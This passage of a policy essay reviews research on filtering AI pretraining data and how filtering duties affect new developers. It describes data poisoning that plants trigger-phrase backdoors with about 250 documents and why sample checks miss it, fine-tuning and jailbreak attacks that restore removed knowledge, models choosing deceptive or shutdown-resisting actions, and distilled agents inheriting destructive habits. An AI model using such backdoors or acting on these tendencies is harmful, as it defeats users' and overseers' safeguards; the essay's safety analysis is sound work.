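*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so the model's accuracy above chance fell by a third. At the setting the researchers chose, scores for general knowledge, coding and prose showed no significant drop.

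This effect is much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the unfiltered model had little relevant knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

Their most useful finding for other developers is that a classifier can score well in testing and still fail to reduce a model's harmful knowledge. They compared six classification methods on documents written by a language model. A large model following written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when they filtered the pretraining data with the small model and used the large one as a second check, the pretrained model's harmful knowledge rose slightly. The test documents had apparently been a poor stand-in for real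 web pages, which became clear only after pretraining.

An entrant that can afford a classifier but not the test runs could therefore ship a filter that has no effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the cost keeps most academic and non-profit groups out of this research. She added that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can afford it but reveal very little.

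Well-funded developers can also fail at filtering. According to Fortune, OpenAI reported filtering the pretraining data of its open-weight model gpt-oss, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that Wallace and colleagues found the filtering ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of a filter matter a lot. They add that filters are hard to compare because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used.

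Recent system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's testing and safety, give few details about data filtering. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Its account of the training data does not specify which subjects the company filtered or how much text it removed. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it filters data to maintain quality, reduce risks and limit personal information, without giving figures. These descriptions could fit either a thorough biosecurity filter or a program that deletes spam and duplicates. Reflection AI, a much smaller company, was more explicit about what its filtering for Beam had left out.

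### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Most filters delete whole documents, so they can discard a harmless news story because of one paragraph, or keep a hazardous sentence because the rest of the page is ordinary. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They aimed to train a model with as little medical knowledge as possible while preserving its knowledge of biology.

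Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered to remove medical text. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, and in the most effective version, they replaced each one with a placeholder from which the model learned nothing. At the largest size, the resulting model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they deleted whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other subjects.

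Both kinds of filtering became more effective, relative to an unfiltered model, as the models grew, which is encouraging for large developers. The filtered models still improved at medicine as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones.

The experiment gives less support to document filtering as a defence against fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. For the largest model, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical ability after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* had found document filtering more than ten times as durable as post-training methods. The experiments used different post-training safeguards and tests, and medicine is a much broader subject than the biology in the earlier work, so a document filter may let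 far more of it through. Even with these differences, the results don't support treating the tenfold figure as a general property of filtering.

Removing knowledge could also make a model harder to control, since it might fail to recognise a dangerous question. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained on data with individual tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused others. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer that filters whole documents, the cheaper and more common method, may therefore have to do more work on refusals afterwards.

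Imperfect labels were less of a problem than critics of filtering have feared. Rathi and Radford found that, with enough pretraining, a weak classifier could still filter effectively if they set it to remove more text. This also removes more harmless material, a loss that a developer with plentiful data can bear more easily than one working in a small language.

### Toxic text

The results are quite different for toxic text, such as insults and hatred. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion parameters on a clean web dataset mixed with posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total. Every model received the same amount of clean text, so the toxic posts did not replace any of it.

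Adding toxic text to the training data made models more toxic before any correction. On one set of prompts, the toxicity score rose from 41.4 out of 100 with clean data to 49.5 when 10 per cent of the data came from 4chan. But the models trained on toxic text were easier to correct. When Li and colleagues lightly steered the models' internal activity away from toxicity, the score fell to 36.3 for the clean model and 16.3 for the 4chan model, with almost no loss of general ability. A common form of post-training based on preferred answers lowered the scores to 38.9 and 27.5. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the scores were nearly the same, at 39.3 and 37.6. With steering, the benefit began to shrink once toxic text exceeded 10 per cent of the data. Li and colleagues think correction is easier because a model trained on plenty of abuse represents it more distinctly, so a developer can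 suppress it without disturbing much else.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found something similar for harmful requests more broadly. They scored web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. After ordinary safety training, almost all the models refused harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

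| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus unsafe text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus educational text on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags on unsafe text, which the model then steers away from | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues found that a model trained on only the safest text was less safe than one trained on unfiltered data. The safety improvements came from material they added, including 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. This costs more than deletion because a language model has to generate the new text, so the results do not help an entrant that wants to save money by leaving its data unchanged.

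*Deep Ignorance* tested some of these models against further attacks. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a series of examples could still get round their safeguards. The paper suggests that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities. A model needs precise facts to help with a dangerous experiment, and those facts appear in only a small part of the web. Being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request requires no such facts, and a model can learn either from almost any large collection of human writing.

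That explanation fits the evidence so far, although nobody has tested it directly by filtering both kinds of text from the same large model's training data. Casper and colleagues also conclude in their review that filtering out a whole area of science can build durable safeguards, but filtering out toxicity or narrow scientific topics does not. Several people worked on both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

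The toxicity findings also depend on the safeguards staying in place. Steering happens while the model is running, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can turn it off. Turning it off in Li and colleagues' experiment would leave the models with the score of 49.5 instead of 41.4. Keeping toxic text in the training data therefore makes more sense for a company that runs the model itself than for one that publishes the weights.

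### Text about AI

Training data may also affect whether a model deceives its users, seeks power or resists being shut down. The web contains many stories and research papers about AI systems that do these things. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave the same way. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, then asked each to choose between a well-behaved and a misbehaving action in thousands of invented situations.

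A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misbehaving action 45 per cent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9 per cent of the documents, cut this to 31 per cent. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well to the unfiltered data cut it to 9 per cent, although they made up only about 1 per cent of the training data. These documents described situations like those in the test, which might have exaggerated the improvement, but the model's rate of misbehaviour also fell from 40 to 6 per cent on questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents.

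The advantage persisted after ordinary post-training. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text and 9 per cent for the one also trained on the added documents. General ability fell by at most 4 percentage points on average. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit even when they added the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model without starting again.

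These were multiple-choice questions about hypothetical situations, so the answers are weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools. But as far as the result holds, the most helpful data work is an addition that a small developer could afford, and filtering is a poor substitute for it. As with toxicity, bad examples did not simply make the model worse. A model given extra stories of misbehaving AI chose badly more often at first, at 51 per cent, but after post-training it did better than the model trained on ordinary text.

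### Harmless text that filters remove

Every filter also removes some material by mistake. Chen and colleagues found that an over-aggressive weapons filter did its main damage to ordinary chemistry and biology. A developer that sets its filter strictly, perhaps because a regulator is watching, may produce a model that is worse at answering a pharmacist's or a medical student's questions. The harm is hard to see in general tests because biology is a small part of the score, and *Deep Ignorance* warns that heavy filtering may have effects that standard tests miss.

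Toxicity filters can discard harmless writing by minority speakers. Words that are insulting in one community are everyday speech in another, and a blocklist or classifier may be built around one group's usage. A model trained on little text in a dialect may then serve its speakers badly. Casper and colleagues list bias in content moderation among the main difficulties of filtering, and cite four studies of it from 2021 to 2025. They also note that web text covers a huge number of languages, which makes the problem harder.

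Careless filtering can therefore make a model both less safe and less useful than no filtering would. A developer that deletes every page containing a rude word may end up with a model that is harder to correct and less familiar with some of its users. A duty based on how much text a developer removed would reward this kind of filtering.

### Poisoned documents

An attacker can also poison the training data by publishing documents that teach a model to behave badly whenever a particular phrase appears. The model acts normally the rest of the time, so ordinary tests may miss the fault. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

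Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. In each model's training data they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not work reliably at any size, but 250 worked at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

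Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing chatbot on a mixture that included poisoned examples. It learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. This result is relevant to newcomers that never pretrain a model, because many buy fine-tuning data from contractors or collect it from the web.

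Sample checks like those in China's standard would almost never find such an attack. If documents average about 1,200 tokens, a random sample of 10,000 documents from the largest model's training set would have about a 1 per cent chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Filters for hazardous subjects would not help much either, because poisoned documents need not mention them. A gibberish filter would have caught these documents, but an attacker with a different aim could write normal-looking text.

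The size of their datasets does not protect large developers, and they may give attackers more opportunities because they scrape more of the web. Small developers are not automatically safer, and those that copy a public dataset inherit whatever is in it. Careful sourcing matters for both. The effect of 250 poisoned documents on models much larger than 13 billion parameters is unknown, and producing gibberish is a mild fault. In a separate test by Souly and colleagues, where the trigger switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

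### Which harms, and which developers

Less thorough filtering of training data clearly makes a model less safe when the danger lies in specialised scientific knowledge, the developer publishes the weights, and the model is capable enough to make that knowledge useful. A small start-up's model of 1 billion parameters knows too little about weapons for a missing filter to make much difference. A missing filter matters more in a large open-weight model such as Beam, because its developer cannot add the protection after releasing the weights.

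The result does not cover every serious harm, and hacking is one example. A model learns to attack software largely by learning to write and understand it, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence. In June 2026 Anthropic said that any cyber skill in its Claude Sonnet 5 model probably came from general ability and not from targeted training. Choosing what to train on may still have some effect. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes that model's relative weakness at cyber attacks and biological threats partly to Anthropic's avoidance of relevant training. A newcomer could also leave out such training at no cost.

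A company that keeps its weights private has other safeguards besides filtering training data. It can screen prompts and replies, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way, because people had downloaded their own copies. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Users can also remove any screening software that comes with an open-weight model, which leaves only the safeguards the developer built into the weights.

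So the safety gap from filtering training data should depend more on how a developer releases its model than on the developer's size. An incumbent that publishes its weights has the same problem as an entrant that does. But entrants often publish their weights to win users, so a filtering duty they could not afford to meet, or an exemption from it, would affect the safety of their models more than the same change would affect the models of a company that sells access.

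Filtered models kept their low scores after harmless fine-tuning, so one developer's filter could also protect the products of thousands of companies that build on its model, including those with no safety staff. If the developer doesn't filter its data, those products lack this protection, and the companies can't add a filter without pretraining the model again.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining work for *Deep Ignorance*, doubts that filtering will be enough. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution when attackers can still fine-tune a model on the missing material or include it in the prompt. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models improve, and that open-weight developers should invest heavily in models that resist tampering.

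## How new developers respond to a duty or an exemption

A new developer that faces a data duty can do all the work, do some of it, rely on work others have done, or try to avoid the rule. Neither the EU nor the United States requires developers of general-purpose models to filter their data, so the documented examples mostly involve lighter duties or companies that made one of these choices to save money.

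### Doing the work, or some of it

The teams behind Apertus and SmolLM complied in full with the EU's training-data summary requirement. A filtering duty would be harder to meet. A new developer that met one in full could give its model the same protection as an incumbent's, but it would spend a much larger share of its budget and have to cut spending elsewhere, probably on computing or staff.

A word list is the cheapest filter, and it can work well for a technical subject with a distinctive vocabulary. In *Deep Ignorance*, deleting every document that a blocklist flagged left models with as little knowledge of hazardous biology as filtering that also used a classifier. However, the blocklist alone removed nearly twice as much text, and a new developer with little data can spare less. Filtering abusive language with a word list may make a model harder to correct. Crude filtering may therefore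 leave a new developer with a worse product more often than with a more dangerous one.

An entrant can also drop sources it cannot check and train on less data. After the GDPR, European firms similarly stored about a quarter less data than comparable American ones. The loss of quality depends on how fast a model's error falls as data grows. Jagadeesan and colleagues take an exponent of 0.34 for this relationship from research on language models. At that rate, cutting the data by a tenth raises the part of the error that more data could remove by about 4 per cent, and halving the data raises it by about 27 per cent. An entrant could probably tolerate the 4 per cent increase but not the 27 per cent one.

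The effect on safety depends on which sources an entrant drops. Dropping scraped scientific papers might remove a lot of hazardous knowledge by accident. Keeping only the mildest text could make its model easier to misuse after fine-tuning, as Maini and colleagues found with a model trained on the safest data.

### Building on an open-weight model

Most entrants avoid the work by starting from a model that someone else has pretrained. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) mentions Nous Research, which fine-tunes Meta's Llama models, and DeepSeek, which built small models on Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

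Building on a supplier's model helps competition in finished products but does little for competition in pretraining, since the entrant depends on a supplier that may be a rival. The entrant also inherits the safety effects of whatever filtering the supplier did or skipped. Customers cannot easily tell from the entrant's EU summary what filtering the supplier did, because the summary covers only the data that the entrant added.

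### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It lets a new developer pay to use someone else's model instead of doing much of the slow work of collecting and checking good examples.

The largest documented cases involve Chinese companies. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say this shortened the companies' development time and cut their costs. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*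 (2026) had already accused three of the six companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Neither document gives evidence that these companies were avoiding data rules, and Alibaba is not a struggling newcomer. The companies wanted capable models quickly and cheaply. But distillation would also help a company get round a data duty. A polished chatbot's answers contain little abuse and few instructions for making weapons, so they would probably pass a sampling test like China's. The EU's summary requires a developer to name the model that generated its text, if that model is on the market, but a company that had broken the other developer's terms of use would have a strong reason not to name it.

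Distillation does not remove the need for pretraining. Most of the skills that the agencies list, such as coding, legal work and step-by-step reasoning, are ones developers improve after pretraining. A distilled model can still contain hazardous knowledge from the unfiltered web text it was pretrained on.

Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It sells the models that these companies copied, so it has an interest in the argument, and it gives no measurements of the copies' safety. Experiments on smaller models partly support it, including ones that used distillation legitimately:

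- In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers distilled harmless instruction-following data into three small models. All three became easier to attack on most safety tests. On one test, the share of attacks that succeeded against Google's Gemma model rose by 35 percentage points. Changing the format of the training examples reduced the damage.
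- In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained models on a safer model's responses in order to make them resist attacks, and they became less safe. Attacks on the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, succeeded only 3.1 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that students magnify a teacher's small faults, and that harmless examples close to harmful subjects blur the student's sense of what to refuse.
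- In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students picked up a teacher's destructive habits even though the researchers had cleaned the training data. The students mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions but chose destructive actions more often when instructions were ambiguous. Their scores on general tests barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

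The last of these results is a problem for any duty that covers only data, because inspecting the training set would not have caught the fault. The researchers recommend testing how both teacher and student behave. Most entrants, though, would choose a leading company's model as the teacher, so a badly behaved teacher is probably the smaller worry for them. Their main risk is that distillation weakens the safeguards their own model already had.

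Distillation can also transfer safety from one model to another. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes using SafeLM, the small model that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on safety material, to teach a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied corrections token by token. This worked best when combined with ordinary instruction data. Without that data, the paper's measure of vulnerability rose from 9.87 to 13.49 per cent, and general ability fell from 51.10 to 47.35 per cent. A newcomer could use this method with an open-weight teacher. It would be harder with a model behind a paid interface, which usually returns text without the detailed probabilities that the corrections depend on.

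Distillation has probably done more than any exemption to lower the cost of catching up, but incumbents can restrict it. The American agencies advise companies to detect suspicious customers and subtly alter the answers they receive. A start-up flagged by mistake could unknowingly train on spoiled data.

### Avoiding the rule

A developer close to a computing threshold can stay under it with fairly little loss in performance. A model of 70 billion parameters trained on as many tokens as Beam reaches almost exactly the EU's 10²⁵ operations. Using a tenth less data would bring it down to 9 × 10²⁴ and raise removable error by the 4 per cent mentioned above. The developer could also train a smaller model and let it do more computing each time it answers a question, since, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing thresholds count only the computing used in training.

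Outsiders would struggle to prove that a company had done either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of how governments could monitor computing, concludes that no regime can independently check reported figures by technical means, or rule out that a developer has avoided the threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or splitting a training run into parts. Most entrants are so far below the threshold that they have no need to avoid it, so avoidance matters mainly to the most ambitious ones.

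The clearest examples of ignoring a rule come from incumbents. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no EU training-data summary seven months after the duty began. Ignoring the duty has become riskier, because since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can restrict access to a model as well as fine its provider (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An entrant with no European staff or income may still decide that the rule won't be enforced against it.

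A subtler way to avoid a duty is to comply only on paper. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson model a vendor that chooses how much to document and how much to reduce harm. Customers buy only if the documentation meets a minimum standard, and the regulator can punish harm only if somebody produces evidence of it. The vendor documents exactly the minimum. In their numerical example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 37 per cent when customers find it hard to switch supplier, to 27 per cent when switching is easier, and to zero when independent auditors can also investigate.

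The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies well to training data, which customers cannot see. It also suggests that incumbents have more room than entrants to comply only on paper, because more of their customers have built products around one supplier. An entrant whose customers can leave at short notice risks losing them if they find out it has done this.

The last option is to leave the market or never enter it. In the survey by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven German app developers withdrew an app because of the GDPR. Exits by AI developers are harder to observe, because developers who abandon a plan to pretrain a model seldom announce it, and a company that skips one country may have several reasons. Exit reduces competition, but its effect on safety depends on whether careless or careful developers leave first.

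### How leniency can help a newcomer compete

Jagadeesan and colleagues show how an entrant can benefit from lighter scrutiny. In their model, a company starts with unlabelled examples. It labels some with the best-performing answer and the rest with the safest answer, then fits one statistical model to all of them. The two answers are correlated but not identical, so labelling more examples for safety worsens performance.

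Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that each company has a limit on how unsafe its model can be before its reputation suffers, and that the incumbent's limit is stricter than the newcomer's (τ_I < τ_E). One reason is that laws often target the companies that use the most computing. Another is that a company with more users is more likely to have its failures noticed, so an incumbent may face a stricter standard even if the law treats everyone equally. Each company picks the mixture of training data that performs best within its limit, and every customer chooses the better-performing model.

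Suppose that the incumbent has unlimited data and the entrant has no safety limit at all. The smallest dataset with which the entrant can match the incumbent is then, up to a constant factor:

N = (√L − √τ_I)^(−2/ν)

L measures how far apart the safest and best-performing answers are, and ν, about 0.34 for language models, measures how fast error falls as data grows. The bracket is the performance that the incumbent gives up for safety, which more data cannot restore. The entrant only has to get its error below that fixed amount, which it can do with a finite dataset.

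Small changes in the incumbent's limit greatly change how much data the entrant needs. If the incumbent has to label 30 per cent of its data for safety instead of 20 per cent, the formula implies that the entrant needs only about an eleventh as much data. If the incumbent's limit is very loose, or if safety and performance nearly coincide, the entrant's advantage disappears and the amount of data it needs becomes enormous.

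This can work even when the incumbent's data is limited. When the incumbent's dataset is small, the entrant needs about as much data. In a middle range, a tenfold increase in the incumbent's data multiplies the amount the entrant needs by only about 5.6. Above that range, more incumbent data doesn't change how much the entrant needs.

If the entrant also faces a limit, the amount of data it needs rises steeply as its limit approaches the incumbent's, and with identical limits it could never catch an incumbent with unlimited data. In this model, lenient treatment opens the market only by letting the entrant sell a less safe product.

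That last result is too strong for data filtering because it depends on safety reducing performance. In *Deep Ignorance*, removing text on hazardous biology caused no apparent loss on general tests. An exemption from a narrow, well-built filter would therefore mostly save the entrant money without making its AI noticeably better. The theoretical model fits a crude or very broad filter more closely. Such a filter would remove useful text, for instance in chemistry, from an incumbent's training data, and an exempt entrant could then win over chemists.

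Jagadeesan and colleagues also consider only whether the entrant can match the incumbent, not whether it survives afterwards. They assume that customers do not care about safety for its own sake, but a hospital or bank may care a great deal and might prefer the incumbent's model even if the entrant's performed slightly better.

### Rules for suppliers and for the companies that build on them

The other two models concern entrants that build on somebody else's system. Laufer and colleagues model one creator and one specialist. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for either company or both. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. The creator chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist either adds more or abandons the project. In this model, safer products earn more, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before.

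In the simplest version of Laufer and colleagues' model, with revenue split equally, each company adds 0.25 units of safety when there is no rule, so the product reaches 0.50. If a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.40, which is less than the companies already achieve, the creator stops spending on safety because the specialist must meet the requirement anyway. The specialist then does all the safety work and stops at 0.40. The product is a fifth less safe, the creator's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.20, and the specialist's falls from 0.19 to 0.04. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will make the product less safe in this way however the companies share the revenue, as long as each receives some.

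Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the creator has to reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not have reached this result without the rule, because once the creator had done its part, the specialist would have earned more by doing less than it had promised. For an entrant that builds on an incumbent's model, a duty on both could therefore be better than a duty on the entrant alone, and sometimes better than no duty.

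Tsoy reaches a different conclusion about weak rules. In Tsoy's analysis, one provider enters first and decides how much to spend on making its model safe. Several competing companies then negotiate fees for using it, decide how much safety work to add, and finally choose how much to produce. These companies bear the cost of accidents, and the provider benefits from safety only through the fees it can charge.

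In this model, a minimum standard for the companies has no effect if it is below the level they would choose anyway, and a higher one makes their products safer. The provider never responds by spending less. A minimum standard for the provider also never lowers total safety, although the companies may do less. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues to their simpler assumption about costs, and to their not modelling competition between the companies or bargaining over fees in the same way.

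Strict standards cut profits, so some companies may stop using the model even if the provider stays. Subsidies for safety work avoid this but cost public money. Tsoy also assumes that the regulator can enforce its rules perfectly, that the companies are alike, and that AI does not let one of them drive out the others. The last assumption is doubtful in a market where newcomers hope to drive out their competitors.

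Which result applies to real entrants probably depends on how many companies build on a model and how they pay for it. But both results assume that a company building on a model can make up for its supplier's lack of effort. It can do so for refusal training but not for filtering, because a fine-tuner cannot remove knowledge from a model by choosing better data. Under a strict rule about hazardous knowledge that applied only to fine-tuners, a fine-tuner would have to use a filtered base model, if one existed, or offer no product. A supplier could not free-ride on its customers' filtering, but it could easily leave them with a duty they could not meet.

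### Thresholds by computing, cost or revenue

Lawmakers who want to spare small developers usually apply rules only above a threshold. Supporters of a threshold based on computing argue that a company able to afford a very large training run can also afford compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favours a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and would have regulators raise it over time. Only a few companies would exceed it, once or twice a year each, and all others would avoid the burden of compliance.

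The amount of computing used in training also has practical advantages. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that developers can estimate it before training, that it can be measured reliably, and that outsiders such as the operators of computing facilities may be able to check it. Early estimates matter most for data duties, because a developer has to know before pretraining whether it must filter its data.

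The report still advises against setting the threshold by computing alone, because computing is only a proxy for risk. Distillation makes it a less reliable proxy, because a company can gain a strong model's abilities with far less training. A fixed threshold also covers more developers as computing gets cheaper.

Another problem with thresholds based on training cost is deciding whose costs to count. Appenzeller and Perault describe a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on examples of reasoning. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, and that the research behind it at both companies cost nearly $1 billion. A law with a $100 million threshold could cover or exempt this model, depending on how it defines training cost. They also estimate that up to 90 per cent of a model's true cost comes before the final run, in experiments and failed attempts.

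Appenzeller and Perault want thresholds based on revenue instead. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and so stands to gain if lawmakers exempt them. They argue that revenue shows whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors, whereas a start-up may spend heavily on training before it has any customers. Revenue is also easy to measure. They acknowledge that a low threshold would still cover young companies, and criticise a proposal in Colorado for setting it at $5 million. They suggest borrowing much higher figures from other bills, such as $550 billion in a proposed American competition law and $100 billion in a Texas proposal.

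Those figures undermine the case. An annual revenue threshold of $550 billion would exempt Google and Microsoft, along with every company whose main business is AI. A threshold of $100 billion would still exempt the developers of some of the most capable models. A much lower threshold would meet the firm's stated aim of protecting start-ups without exempting so many large companies.

Although revenue is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford paperwork, it is a bad guide to which should filter training data, because a developer can publish a powerful open-weight model before it earns anything. By the time its revenue reaches the threshold, people will have downloaded the weights. The California report similarly points out that any threshold based on company size could miss a small developer with an influential model, such as DeepSeek, and catch a huge company in another industry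 that is only trying out AI.

A threshold based on computing power, regularly updated and combined with tests of what the model can do, would suit filtering duties better. Lawmakers could also consider whether the developer will publish the model's weights, since filtering matters most for those models. Tests come too late to trigger filtering for the model being tested, but testing the developer's previous model or a small trial version could give some warning. The case for a revenue threshold is stronger for duties that consist mostly of documents and audits.

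### Protecting everyone through a few suppliers

The best reply to the complaint about exemptions is that most entrants don't need a duty of their own. If the law requires a few large suppliers to filter their data, the thousands of companies that build on their models will be building on filtered data too. In Tsoy's model, too, a provider's safety spending helps every customer, so its value grows with the number of customers. The fixed cost of filtering falls on the companies with the largest budgets to spread it over.

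Williams and colleagues expect rules of this kind to be necessary, and recommend that the rules require suppliers to reduce the risk from later changes to their models. They do not think such rules will always be enough, because a supplier cannot predict every modification and a fine-tuner can add dangerous abilities as well as remove safeguards. A supplier that is responsible for what its customers do might also forbid useful changes. Williams and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary guidance for fine-tuners and imposing binding duties only on those that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

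Filtering pretraining data partly answers this objection, because its protection survived ordinary fine-tuning better than refusal training did. But this only helps entrants that choose a filtered model, and a start-up may prefer an unfiltered one because it is cheaper, better at biology, or available in the right language. It also doesn't help with entrants such as Reflection AI, which pretrain their own models and supply them to others. If they are exempt and don't filter their data, every company that builds on their models will lack that protection too.

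Rules that only large suppliers can meet may also reduce competition, giving newcomers safe models to build on but leaving pretraining to the incumbents. Some governments would accept that, but those hoping for new developers of their own would be disappointed.

### When both complaints hold

Exempting entrants supports only the complaint about safety, because entry becomes easier but some entrants' models will be less safe than an incumbent's. Strictly enforcing an expensive duty supports only the complaint about competition, because some entrants leave or switch to an incumbent's model, and those that remain have to do the work properly. A cheap duty, such as the EU's training-data summary, gives little support to either complaint.

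A training-data duty both favours large developers and makes newcomers' models less safe when it is expensive, applies to entrants that pretrain their own models, and is enforced by checking documents more closely than data or models. Careful entrants then pay for real filtering, and some run out of money or give up pretraining. Careless entrants buy a word list to filter with, write a good report and stay in the market. The harm must also be one that filtering prevents and later safeguards do not, mainly harm from specialised knowledge in capable open-weight models.

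If the duty drives out the safer new developers, the market becomes more concentrated, and the entrants that remain may be less safe on average than entrants would have been without the duty.

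## Whether smaller developers' models are less safe today

If smaller developers do less careful data work than large ones, their models may already be less safe. Several organisations now publish safety scores for many developers, and the smaller ones usually score lower. But some of the worst scores went to very rich companies, and most of the tests measure failures that filtering pretraining data would not prevent.

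Small start-ups seldom appear in these comparisons. The companies that most resemble newcomers, such as Mistral in France and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, are small compared with Google but can afford to pretrain capable models. The scores cover almost none of the thousands of companies that fine-tune other developers' models.

### Company policies and model behaviour

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven AI researchers and governance experts assigned grades based on model cards, research papers, benchmark results and the companies' survey answers, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, averaged the experts' grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according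 to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

These grades are for companies, not models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that they do not certify how safely any model performs in use, because they combine technical assessment with matters such as governance and transparency. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades in four of the six domains, with the companies in order of overall rank:

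| Company | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D- | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | C- | D- | F | D |
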